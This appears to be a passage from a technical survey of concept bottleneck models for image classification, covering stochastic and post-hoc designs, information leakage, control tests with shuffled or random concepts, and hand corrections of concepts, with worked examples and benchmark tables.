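*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by having the encoder predict a joint normal distribution over all the concept logits, with a mean μ for each logit and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the logits vary together. The matrix can be the same for all images, which lets a person inspect it once, or the encoder can compute a new one for each image, which is more flexible. The model draws yes/no concept values from this distribution and averages the label predictor's output over the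 draws. During training, a penalty on the links between concepts discourages accidental ones.

When a user sets logit 1 to a new value η₁, the mean of logit 2 becomes

μ₂ + (Σ₂₁/Σ₁₁)·(η₁ − μ₁)

In an invented example, logit 1 stands for a yellow primary colour and has a mean of −1, while logit 2 stands for a yellow crown and has a mean of −0.5. Both have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If the correction sets logit 1 to 2, the mean of logit 2 rises by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, to 1.9. The probability of a yellow crown then rises from about 0.38 to about 0.87.

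Under the percentile rule, switching a concept "on" lowers its logit if that logit is already above the 95th percentile, which pushes the related concepts the wrong way. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead search a range of plausible logits for the one that best fits the user's correction.

Park objects that this search slows each correction and gives only an approximate update. The covariance matrix is also large, with 6,328 distinct entries for 112 concepts. Park's latent-class model instead uses typical combinations of concepts, called profiles. For each image, the encoder predicts the probability of each profile and of each concept within each profile. Concepts are independent within a profile, so they depend on one another only through uncertainty about which profile is right.

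Park illustrates this with photographs of faces. Earrings and necklaces tend to appear together because both belong to a dressed-up look. Suppose the encoder assigns equal probability to two profiles, "dressed up" and "casual". Suppose also that 90 per cent of dressed-up people and 10 per cent of casual people wear earrings, while 80 per cent and 20 per cent, respectively, wear a necklace. The probability of a necklace is then 0.5. If a user confirms the earrings, Bayes' rule multiplies each profile's weight by its probability of earrings and rescales. The probability of "dressed up" rises to 0.9, and the probability of a necklace becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. This update is exact and needs only a few multiplications.

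On CUB, Park's model reached 72.4 per cent accuracy, against 69.9 for a stochastic model with a separate matrix for each image and 67.5 for a model with independent probabilities. On CIFAR-100 it reached 40.0 per cent, against 39.3 for independent probabilities. The gain may be larger on CUB's bird images partly because the dataset's class-level labels allow at most 200 combinations, which suits a model built from typical combinations especially well.

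### The optional side channel

If the concept list is incomplete, a designer can add a side channel. The simplest kind is a set of unlabelled units in the concept layer. These units can also learn the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that such a model had high accuracy without corrections, but correcting its concepts had little effect.

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to keep the extra accuracy without losing this control. They modelled the named and unnamed units with one joint normal distribution, so that correcting a named concept also shifts the unnamed units that vary with it. They also added a second task loss, computed with all the named concepts set to their true values, to penalise a model that ignores corrected concepts.

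The extra loss mattered more as the side channel grew. With 20 unnamed units, the model responded to concept corrections even without the extra loss. With 500 units, correcting the concepts left accuracy almost unchanged without the extra loss, but with it the model responded about as well as the 20-unit model. Users still cannot interpret the unnamed units.

### Fitting concept directions to a frozen backbone

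All of these designs need a training set with concept labels, and most also retrain the backbone. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) showed how to leave the backbone frozen and learn the concepts from a few images from outside the training set.

For each concept, they took 50 images that show it and 50 that do not, and ran them through the backbone to get their hidden states. A linear support vector machine then found the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The vector v at right angles to this boundary is the concept's direction. For a new image with hidden state h, the concept value is

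(h · v) / (v · v)

which measures how far h extends along v. If v is (1, 2), an image with hidden state (3, 1) gets a value of 5/5 = 1, and one with (3, 4) gets 11/5 = 2.2.

The last step fits a linear label predictor to these values, minimising both the task loss and an elastic net penalty on the weights, α Σ|w| + (1 − α) Σw². The first term of the penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, so each class depends on fewer concepts. This follows the order of sequential training, since the concept values are fixed before the label predictor learns from them.

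If no example images are available and the backbone is CLIP, the text vector for a word such as "stripes" can serve as the direction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also offer a side channel for designers who need more accuracy. They freeze the finished model, train a second linear predictor on h to correct the remaining errors, and add its scores to those from the concepts. The second predictor can be removed to see how well the concepts perform alone.

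| Task and measure | Original model | Concepts only | With side channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| CUB, accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000), AUROC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC), AUROC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, so guessing scores 0.5. The skin models used only eight concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say both skin models match the original model, which is accurate for HAM10000 but overstates the result for ISIC, where using the concepts alone lowered AUROC by 0.085. On CIFAR-100, replacing the 170 concepts learned from images with 527 from CLIP's text vectors raised accuracy from 0.520 to 0.600.

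### Label-free models

CLIP's text vectors work as concept directions only when CLIP is also the backbone. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues removed that restriction by using CLIP as a teacher for any backbone.

"Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models" starts with a concept list from GPT-3 and removes phrases longer than 30 characters, near-copies of class names, near-duplicates of other phrases, and concepts that CLIP hardly detects in the training images. CLIP then scores every remaining concept on every training image, producing a table with one row per image and one column per concept.

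Next, they trained a linear layer W_c that turns the backbone's hidden state into concept values. For each concept, training compares two lists of numbers across the images, the unit's values q and CLIP's scores P. It rescales both lists to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, cubes every entry, and maximises the cosine similarity:

sim = (q³ · P³) / (‖q³‖ ‖P³‖)

Cubing gives the most weight to the images that show the concept most strongly. An image three standard deviations above the mean counts as 27 and an image one standard deviation above it as 1, so the unit's activations have to match CLIP's scores mainly on those strong examples. Oikarinen and colleagues then dropped every concept whose similarity on separate validation images was below 0.45, a cut-off they chose by hand.

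Finally, they fitted a linear label predictor with an elastic-net penalty strong enough to leave 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. Their ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts, so each of the 1,000 classes uses less than 1 per cent of them. The whole process took from a few minutes to 20 hours on one graphics processor.

| Dataset | Standard model | Standard model, sparse last layer | Label-free |
|---|---|---|---|
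| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| CUB | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

The middle column shows the accuracy of the backbone's unnamed features under the same limit on weights. The concept model did better than these features on CIFAR-100 and Places365, so its loss of accuracy there comes from using few weights per class rather than from using concepts. On ImageNet, more than half of the 4.1-point loss remains when both models are sparse.

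### Newer designs for frozen backbones

A weakness of these methods is that the model can act as an ordinary linear classifier on the hidden state h, whatever the concepts are called. If one linear layer W_c converts h into concepts and another, W_f, converts concepts into classes, the output is W_f W_c h, and W_f W_c is a single matrix. The model can reproduce any linear classifier on h if it has as many independent concept directions as h has entries and its weights are unrestricted.

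In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) found that some linear models stayed accurate with random strings as concepts. They use a small two-layer network as the encoder, with a ReLU function between the layers that sets negative values to zero, so the matrices no longer merge into one. This removes the algebraic shortcut, but it doesn't guarantee that each unit carries only information about the concept it is named after. To recover accuracy, they also train the label predictor to imitate the output of a linear classifier that works directly on h, which adds no side channel.

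In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) limit how many concepts each decision can use by grouping similar classes into a tree and giving each branching point its own short list of concepts. If the first branching point assigns a probability of 0.9 to "animal" and the next assigns 0.8 to "cat", the score for "cat" is 0.72 times a learned constant. Concepts about vehicles are on other branches and have little influence on the choice between cats and dogs.

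Concepts can also come from the backbone's own features. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts recurring patterns from the hidden states, has a multimodal model name them, and rebuilds each hidden state from a small number of the named patterns. A linear layer then predicts the class.

### Accuracy now

In October 2026, Marcou and colleagues compared several designs with an unrestricted network. They used the full concept lists for CUB and the animal dataset AwA2, as well as shortened lists to test the effect of missing information. The table gives task accuracy in per cent, without corrections.

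| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Yes/no units | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Stochastic | 71.3 | 49.0 | 91.9 | 68.4 |
| Concept embeddings | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Stochastic with side channel | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |

With a full concept list, the bottleneck no longer lowers accuracy on these datasets. However, both full lists count as complete because the concept labels are class-level, and complete lists are rare outside such benchmarks. The unrestricted network uses no concepts, yet its CUB score differs by almost four points between the two set-ups, so small differences in the table mean little.

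With a short list of concepts, the designs that use only yes/no values for named concepts lost around 20 points of accuracy or more. A linear classifier given the true values of the nine animal concepts reached 76.2 per cent. Concept embeddings and the side channel both reached about 92 per cent, which suggests that much of their accuracy came from information outside the nine concepts.

For frozen backbones, *AnyBottle* (2026) reports accuracy equal to or higher than the original model's on six image datasets. Its concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large collection. The method adds concepts in rounds, focusing on images where the bottleneck and the original model disagree. On five of the six datasets, it needed 1/60 to 1/16 as many concepts as a linear classifier that used the same collection.

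### Which design to take when

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Good labels, a nearly complete list, and users who will correct concepts | Independent training with yes/no units | Somewhat less accurate when nobody corrects it |
| The same, with many related concepts | Stochastic or latent-class model | More complex, and learned links between concepts can be wrong |
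| Good labels but an incomplete list, where accuracy matters | Concept embeddings, or a small side channel trained with corrected concepts | Part of the answer rests on unnamed information |
| A finished backbone and about 100 example images per concept | Post-hoc model | Loses accuracy if the list is thin |
| A finished backbone, everyday images and no concept labels | Label-free model, preferably with a non-linear encoder | Concepts are only as reliable as CLIP's scores |

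## Testing whether predictions depend on the named concepts

A model can predict both the concepts and the answer accurately without basing the answer on what the concepts mean. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, using images of handwritten digits. They removed every four and five, kept equal numbers of odd and even digits, and built a model to tell odd from even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are absent from every image, so a label predictor given their true values would be right only half the time. The researchers trained the encoder first, without the odd-or-even labels. The label predictor, which they then trained on the encoder's probabilities, was right 69 per cent of the time.

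The extra accuracy came from small differences between those probabilities. The value for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits. A nine might get 0.03 because it looks like a four, and a zero might get 0.001 (invented numbers). The label predictor can learn which values tend to go with odd digits. Mahinpei and colleagues compared the two units with the images' first principal component, the direction along which the images vary most. Its correlation was −0.72 with one unit and −0.67 with the other, and this component alone could tell odd from even with 86 per cent accuracy.

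Such leakage makes the weights misleading. Someone reading them would conclude that being a four is evidence about whether a digit is odd, even though the data contains no fours. Mahinpei and colleagues give a medical example: a model's predicted probability of increased tremor may predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremor and the disease are not closely linked in the data.

A missing concept makes the problem worse. In another experiment, the answer was yes when at least two of three independent properties were present, but the model had units for only two of them. The true values of two properties determine the answer in half the cases and leave a 50% chance of yes in the rest, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. The third property could be predicted from each of its two units with an AUROC of about 0.75. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing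 property did not solve this, because the unit did not reliably learn that property.

### Where concept units look

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a unit's value. On bird photographs, the units for wing pattern responded to the whole bird, and the maps for leg colour did not highlight the leg. This happened with both joint and independent training. Such results are expected with class-level labels, since anything that identifies the species also predicts the label. However, the maps alone are weak evidence, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept layers.

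Their experiment on knee x-rays is more convincing. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with a predictor that received the concept's true value. The table gives the error (RMSE) in predicting the arthritis grade.

| Model | One concept, range over the ten | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
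| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A joint model with one concept did almost as well as one with all ten. Every single-concept joint model had a lower error than the best predictor that used a concept's true value, so the concept unit must have carried much more information than the finding it was named after. Margeloiu and colleagues consider the sequential models similar to the predictors that used true values, but the sequential models had lower errors for nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09. This fits the digit experiment, where sequentially trained models also leaked information.

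### Defining and measuring leakage

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the information that soft concept values ĉ provide about the answer y once the hard, yes/no values c are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

In the digit experiment, the hard concept values give no information about whether a digit is odd or even, leaving one full bit of uncertainty. A predictor that is right 69 per cent of the time must therefore have received at least 0.11 bits of information about the answer through leakage.

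The formula's result depends on whether c stands for the true labels or for the model's own predictions rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose a model gives one bird a 0.51 probability of having a white throat and another bird 0.99. Both round to 1, but the first prediction is more likely to be wrong, so the exact value helps predict the species even if it reflects nothing except the throat. The formula counts this uncertainty about the throat as leakage when c is the rounded predictions, but not when c is the true labels.

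Soft values are continuous and a model may have hundreds of them, so nobody can calculate this quantity exactly for a real model. Ragkousis and Parbhoo estimate it with decision trees. They first train a tree on the true yes/no concepts, then check whether the encoder's probabilities can split any of its final groups further. Both steps require the same minimum group size, so a new split must come from information in the probabilities. Suppose one group contains 50 birds of each of two species, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. If a threshold on the "white throat" probability divides them into two groups of 50, each with 45 birds of one species and 5 of the other, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the leakage for the original group is 0.53 bits. This method also shows which images and concepts the leakage affects.

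Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, separates leakage about other concepts from leakage about the label. If Cᵢ is the true value of concept i and Ĉᵢ is the model's variable for it, then the variable leaks information about concept j when

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

and about the label Y when

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

The right-hand sides allow for real relationships. A yellow crown is evidence that a bird is mostly yellow, so a "yellow crown" unit may properly carry some information about the bird's main colour. If the unit carries more than the true crown label would, a user may attribute to the crown an effect that comes from another concept on the list. Leakage about the task label can be harder to spot, because the prediction may depend on something that isn't on the list.

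### How linear models bypass their concepts

Models that put two linear layers on a frozen backbone can leak so much that the concept names place no limit on the answer. Their class scores are W_f W_c h, where W_c is the concept layer, W_f the label predictor and h a hidden state with d entries. Now take any ordinary linear classifier on h, with weight matrix A. If W_c has at least d independent rows, the matrix W_cᵀW_c has an inverse, and the label predictor can use

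W_f = A(W_cᵀW_c)⁻¹W_cᵀ

Multiplying this by W_c gives A(W_cᵀW_c)⁻¹(W_cᵀW_c) = A. The model then gives exactly the same answers as the classifier without concepts.

In a small example, h has two entries, and the concept values are h₁ + h₂ for "stripes" and h₁ − h₂ for "hooves". An ordinary classifier scores zebras as 3h₁ + h₂. The concept model gets the same score from 2 × stripes + 1 × hooves. The score would be the same if the two units had unrelated names, even though the current names make the formula look like a sensible explanation.

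Fewer than d concepts can be enough to recover the hidden states, because hidden states tend to occupy only part of the space available to them (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026, *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*). If they all lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, m random directions are enough to recover every hidden state exactly. This remains true if the concept layer applies a reversible function such as tanh to its values, provided that the label predictor can undo it. Real hidden states lie only approximately in such a subspace, so in practice the recovery is imperfect.

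### Control tests

One way to check whether a model bypasses its concepts is to shuffle the concept labels. The tester gives each training image all the labels from another image chosen at random, retrains the model with the same settings, and measures its accuracy on the task. The labels keep their usual frequencies and combinations but no longer describe the images, so a model whose predictions depend on the named concepts should do no better than chance. Park ran this test on CIFAR-100, where chance accuracy is 1 per cent. The yes/no model and the latent-class model both scored 1.0 per cent, and the stochastic model scored 5.0 per cent. The label-free model scored 65.3 per cent, about the same as with the original labels.

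Park had to turn off the label-free method's similarity cut-off because it would have removed every concept, so in normal use the method would have rejected labels this bad. Passing the test also does not prove that each unit tracks the concept it is named after, because a "striped breast" unit that has learned to recognise species from class-level labels would also become useless once the labels were shuffled.

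Park also set every concept to its true value, which should help a model that uses what its concepts mean. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 62.0 to 75.1 per cent for the yes/no model and from 64.3 to 75.1 per cent for the stochastic one, but fell sharply for the label-free model. Label-free units hold continuous scores, so Park replaced each score with an average for images where the concept was present or absent. The label predictor had not been trained on such combinations of scores, which may explain part of the fall.

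Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with either 2,500 random strings of letters, such as "yeoxs", or terms from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. An image-and-text model scored how well each string or term matched each image, and the concept units learned to reproduce those scores. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, linear models scored more than 85 per cent with either list. Switching from relevant concepts to random strings made almost no difference.

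With a ReLU function in the encoder, using random strings as concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points, so the choice of concepts now mattered. The model was still right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. The scores for a random string vary from image to image, and a label predictor can learn from that variation, much as it did with the digits.

The ReLU also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet100, a linear classifier on the hidden state reached 91.3 per cent, and the non-linear concept model reached 82.3. Training the label predictor to imitate the linear classifier raised the concept model's accuracy to 85.5. On Places365, the three accuracies, in the same order, were 47.3, 33.6 and 35.4 per cent. Training by imitation could recover some accuracy by encouraging more leakage, and Tapli and colleagues say these models need further testing for it.

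They also propose a check that needs no concept model. For each image, it takes the 100 highest concept scores, converts them into proportions that add up to 1, and calculates the entropy. An even spread would give log 100, or 4.61, while a relevant concept list should produce a few high scores and a lower entropy. On ImageNet100, the relevant list averaged 3.66, the Roman law terms 4.50 and the random strings 4.57. The averages were much closer for birds, at 4.31, 4.49 and 4.55 respectively, even though the relevant list there was CUB's own attributes. The check can flag an irrelevant list, but a low entropy doesn't show that the scores are correct.

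Random directions are an even simpler control because they need no text. Schmalwasser and colleagues filled the concept layer with random numbers, froze it, and trained only the label predictor. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose towards that of the original backbone as they added directions. Models with real concepts did only slightly better than random layers of the same size, so a concept model's accuracy means little without this comparison.

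Limiting the number of concepts per class makes it harder for a model to bypass the named concepts. The VLG-CBM paper, whose model gets its concept labels from the object detector Grounding DINO, proposed comparing models at the same small number of concepts per class, such as five. The tester strengthens the penalty on the label predictor until each class has about that many non-zero weights, then measures accuracy. A model with random concepts should lose more accuracy under this limit than one with relevant concepts, because reproducing an ordinary classifier usually takes a combination of many random directions.

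Under Oikarinen and colleagues' looser limit of 25 to 35 weights per class, named concepts outperformed the backbone's unnamed features on CIFAR-100 and Places365 but not on CUB or ImageNet. Limiting the number of weights cannot detect a unit that represents a whole class instead of the concept it is named after. If a concept phrase fits only one species, the model can predict that species with a single weight, whether or not it has detected what the phrase describes.

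### When the label predictor hides bad concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the units directly on Elements, a set of computer-drawn objects with known shapes, colours and textures. After training each model, they replaced its label predictor with the correct rule for mapping concepts to the 36 classes. If the units represent the concepts they are named after, accuracy should stay high.

| Labels used to train the concept units | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, learned predictor | Task accuracy, correct rule |
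|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, on images from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct, on very different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 25% of labels randomly wrong | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| From CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| From DINOv3, another vision model | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| From Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

All six models were almost perfect when scored with their learned predictors, but their scores differed under the correct rule. With Grounding DINO's labels, the rule did little better than guessing, which would score about 0.03. Concept accuracy didn't reveal this, probably because most concepts are absent from any one image, so a unit that nearly always returns "absent" is usually right. Grounding DINO learned from natural photographs and often detected nothing in these drawings, so the result doesn't show how it performs on ordinary pictures.

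Random label errors did little harm because they average out during training. With systematic errors, such as marking "boat" whenever there is water, the unit learns a different concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore measure how strongly the label errors correlate with the backbone's features. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, and they conclude Grounding DINO is preferable by this criterion. But Grounding DINO came last by a wide margin in their own test with the correct rule, so the correlation is a poor basis for choosing between labelling models.

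Their check for training images that differ from the task's images worked better, and it needs no concept labels for the task. A classifier learns to distinguish the two sets of images by their hidden states. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the sets is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it makes no mistakes. On Elements, this distance had a correlation above 0.9 with the concept units' error on new images.

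### Remedies and their cost

Hard concepts, which are rounded to yes or no, remove the small differences in value that revealed whether a digit was odd or even. Accuracy drops little when the concept list is reasonably complete, but the loss can exceed 20 points when the list is short. Hard concepts can still leak information in combination, because k yes/no values can carry up to k bits, and identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than eight. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random hard concepts captured a surprising amount of information about digit images.

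Under independent training, the label predictor learns only from true concept values, so it cannot learn to use any extra information in the encoder's probabilities. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports lower accuracy for this method than for joint training. With soft concepts on CUB, independent training reached 63.9 per cent and joint training 70.8. The gap was 2.4 points on AwA2 and 0.5 on aPY, a third image dataset. Some of the joint models' advantage may come from leakage, so these gaps partly measure the accuracy lost by removing it.

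Galliamov and colleagues penalise the information that the concept values C carry about the image X. Their training objective rewards concept values that agree with the concept labels and predict the answer Y, and subtracts this information, I(X; C), multiplied by a weight β. They report less leakage and, in most cases, higher accuracy. On CUB, accuracy rose from 70.8 to 72.7 per cent for the soft joint model and from 64.4 to as much as 69.1 per cent for the hard independent model. On AwA2, most changes were within a point in either direction, and concept accuracy often fell slightly.

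The penalty discourages the units from recording details irrelevant to the answer, such as the background. But the objective still rewards a unit that reveals the species, because that helps predict the answer. A lower I(X; C) therefore doesn't rule out leakage about the label, and a model with this penalty still needs the control tests.

Another approach removes correlations between units but leaves other kinds of dependence. If a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and b = a², the two have zero correlation even though a determines b. Mahinpei and colleagues tested a method that decorrelates the concept layer, and they could still predict each concept from the variables assigned to the others.

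### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list can't be accurate. He cites studies in which people valued accuracy above interpretability, and concludes that a practical model has to get the information that the concepts leave out, I(Y; X | C), through some other route.

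He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's variable Ĉᵢ must divide into a part that a correction changes, C̄ᵢ, and a remainder, Rᵢ. All the remainders together, R, must supply what the named concepts lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The part that a correction changes must also keep the concept's own contribution to the answer:

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Here −i means all the concepts except i. If a remainder held a second copy of "white throat", C̄ᵢ would add nothing new and the left side would be close to zero. The label predictor could then rely on the copy, and correcting the concept would have little effect.

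To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second task loss with all the named concepts set to their true values, much as Marcou and colleagues did for their side channel. He proves that minimising this loss satisfies the first condition, assuming that a correction changes only the concept's own part. For the second condition, he hypothesises that networks will use a concept where its true value already appears rather than encode it again elsewhere, because that is simpler and networks tend to learn simple solutions.

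The main experiment used 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. A model with 500 additional unnamed units and the extra loss identified 73.3 per cent of birds correctly, against 47.6 per cent for an independently trained model without the unnamed units. Their concept predictions were about equally good, with AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.939. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as two independent models trained from different random starts (4.5). Without the extra loss, the overlap fell to 2.0.

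He also applied the loss to an ordinary network with no training target for the concepts. He assigned 22 of its units to the concepts and set those units to the concepts' true values when computing the extra loss. The units learned to predict their assigned concepts with an average AUROC of 0.81, which supports his hypothesis.

Leaked information survives a correction only if it is stored somewhere the correction doesn't change. When each concept is a single number, correcting the concept overwrites the leaked information too. On AwA2 with nine concepts, jointly trained models of this kind started out more accurate than independently trained ones because of the extra loss, but became less accurate as their concepts were corrected.

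These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but they do less to answer the objection that leakage makes a model harder to interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain predictions even in a model without leakage. But if such a model has a linear label predictor, the concept contributions add up exactly to the class score, so the list fails to explain only why the bird belongs to that species. In the model with 500 unnamed units, the list also fails to explain part of the model's own calculation, and that part raised accuracy by almost 26 points.

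Comparing weights does not show whether predictions depend on the named concepts either, because many small contributions can outweigh a few large ones. Five named concepts with weights of 2 contribute at most 10 points to a score, while 500 unnamed units, each with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 0.5, contribute 25. Concept AUROC does not show it either, because a unit can predict its concept well and still leak information, as Espinosa Zarlenga accepts. He also acknowledges that his second condition is probably impossible to measure in many models.

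He largely leaves unanswered the objection that leaked information may include accidental patterns in the training data, such as a background that often appears with one species. He considers this a legitimate concern, but one that applies to neural networks in general. Critics can reply that people use concept layers partly to find such patterns, and that unnamed units make them harder to find.

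Some of the disagreement comes from the word "leakage", which Espinosa Zarlenga also uses for side channels. Someone who objects to a "white throat" unit that encodes the species could still accept a separate group of units labelled as unnamed. If the label predictor is linear, a user can see how many points of each score came from that group, and therefore when the named concepts account for only a small part of the answer.

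## Correcting concepts by hand, and whether people decide better

In the knee example, changing the bone-spur value from 0.2 to 1 raised the score from 0.3 to 1.5 and the probability of severe arthritis from about 0.57 to about 0.82. After such a correction, only the label predictor runs again, not the encoder, so the values for joint space and calcification stay the same.

With a linear label predictor, a correction adds the concept's weight times the change in its value, here 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 points, whatever else the user has changed. If the label predictor is a small network, the same correction can change the score by very different amounts for different patients, and the user has to try it to see the effect.

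The radiologist may be fixing a mistake, or she may only want to see how much the diagnosis depends on the spur and then change the value back. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that a correction can serve as a hint, when the radiologist already knows about a spur and tells the model before it processes the image.

### What value to insert

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) separates the intervention policy, which selects the concept to change, from the strategy, which sets its new value. If a unit holds a probability or a yes/no value, the strategy sets it to 1 or 0. More generally, a scoring function s converts a unit's contents into a probability, and setting the concept to v means replacing those contents with s⁻¹(v).

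For a logit, s⁻¹(1) is infinite, so researchers usually substitute the 95th percentile of the unit's training values. This can work badly for rare concepts. If only about 5 per cent of images show a concept, as with some of the standard bird concepts, the 95th percentile lies near the boundary between images with it and images without it, so switching the concept "on" inserts a rather weak value.

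With concept embeddings, switching a concept on inserts the vector c⁺, which the encoder still computes from the image. This causes problems when the image is unusual.

A person may also be unsure. If the radiologist is 70 per cent confident that she sees a spur, she could enter 0.7, which makes the predicted probability of severe arthritis about 0.74. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) introduced labels for the CUB birds in which people stated how confident they were. It reports that training on uncertain labels may help models handle uncertain corrections.

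### Corrections with the true labels

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing predicted concept values with the dataset's labels. For the knee x-rays, they ranked the ten findings once on separate data and corrected them in that order for every patient. Correcting the first two findings reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

Koh and colleagues found that correcting concepts helped independently trained models most. A joint model with a concept weight λ of 0.01 instead of 1 did slightly worse after corrections, because its units no longer matched the findings they were named after. Corrections also helped a linear label predictor less than the three-layer network, although the two had been about equally accurate beforehand, and the researchers could not explain why.

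For birds, they corrected related concepts together, so that one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour unit. They skipped parts that the photograph did not show and corrected the groups in random order. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. The independently trained model again benefited most. Among the joint models, the one that passed on probabilities gained more from corrections than the more accurate one that passed on logits.

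The bird results are optimistic because the concept labels are assigned by species, so each corrected group narrows down the species. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that correcting every concept reduced the error on CUB to zero. On SkinCon, a set of skin photographs with clinical concepts, full correction still left an error of about 29 per cent. They reproduced the difference with artificial data, where full correction removed all errors when the concept list was complete but left an error of about 13 per cent when half the relevant concepts were missing.

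Koh and colleagues took the x-ray results as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, since most of the inserted values came from a single radiologist's reading. They added that showing this would need careful studies with people.

### Which concept to check first

Nobody will check 112 concepts for every photograph, so the order matters. Shin and colleagues compared several rules for choosing it. The simplest picks the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. Another estimates how much the answer would change once the user reveals the concept's true value:

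(1 − ĉ)·D(ŷ₀‖ŷ) + ĉ·D(ŷ₁‖ŷ)

Here ĉ is the concept's predicted probability, ŷ is the current answer, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the answers with the concept set to 0 and to 1. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions are the same and grows as they become more different.

The table applies both rules to the knee example.

| Concept | Predicted value | Distance from 0.5 | Probability of severe arthritis if absent / present | Expected change |
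|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow joint space | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.18 / 0.62 | 0.037 |
| Bone spur | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.50 / 0.82 | 0.036 |
| Calcification | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.52 / 0.65 | 0.007 |

Under the uncertainty rule, the radiologist checks calcification first, although confirming or ruling it out would not change the diagnosis much. The expected-change rule scores the other two concepts about five times higher. It runs the label predictor twice for each concept, but this takes very little time compared with the radiologist's work.

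On CUB, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 concepts to halve the error when they chose them at random, but only 12 when they used the uncertainty rule. When they corrected whole groups of concepts, they needed 11 of the 28 groups with random choice and 7 with the rule. On SkinCon, the expected-change rule did best, but its lead over random choice was smaller. They also found that sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of images, with more going to the hard ones, worked better than giving every image the same number.

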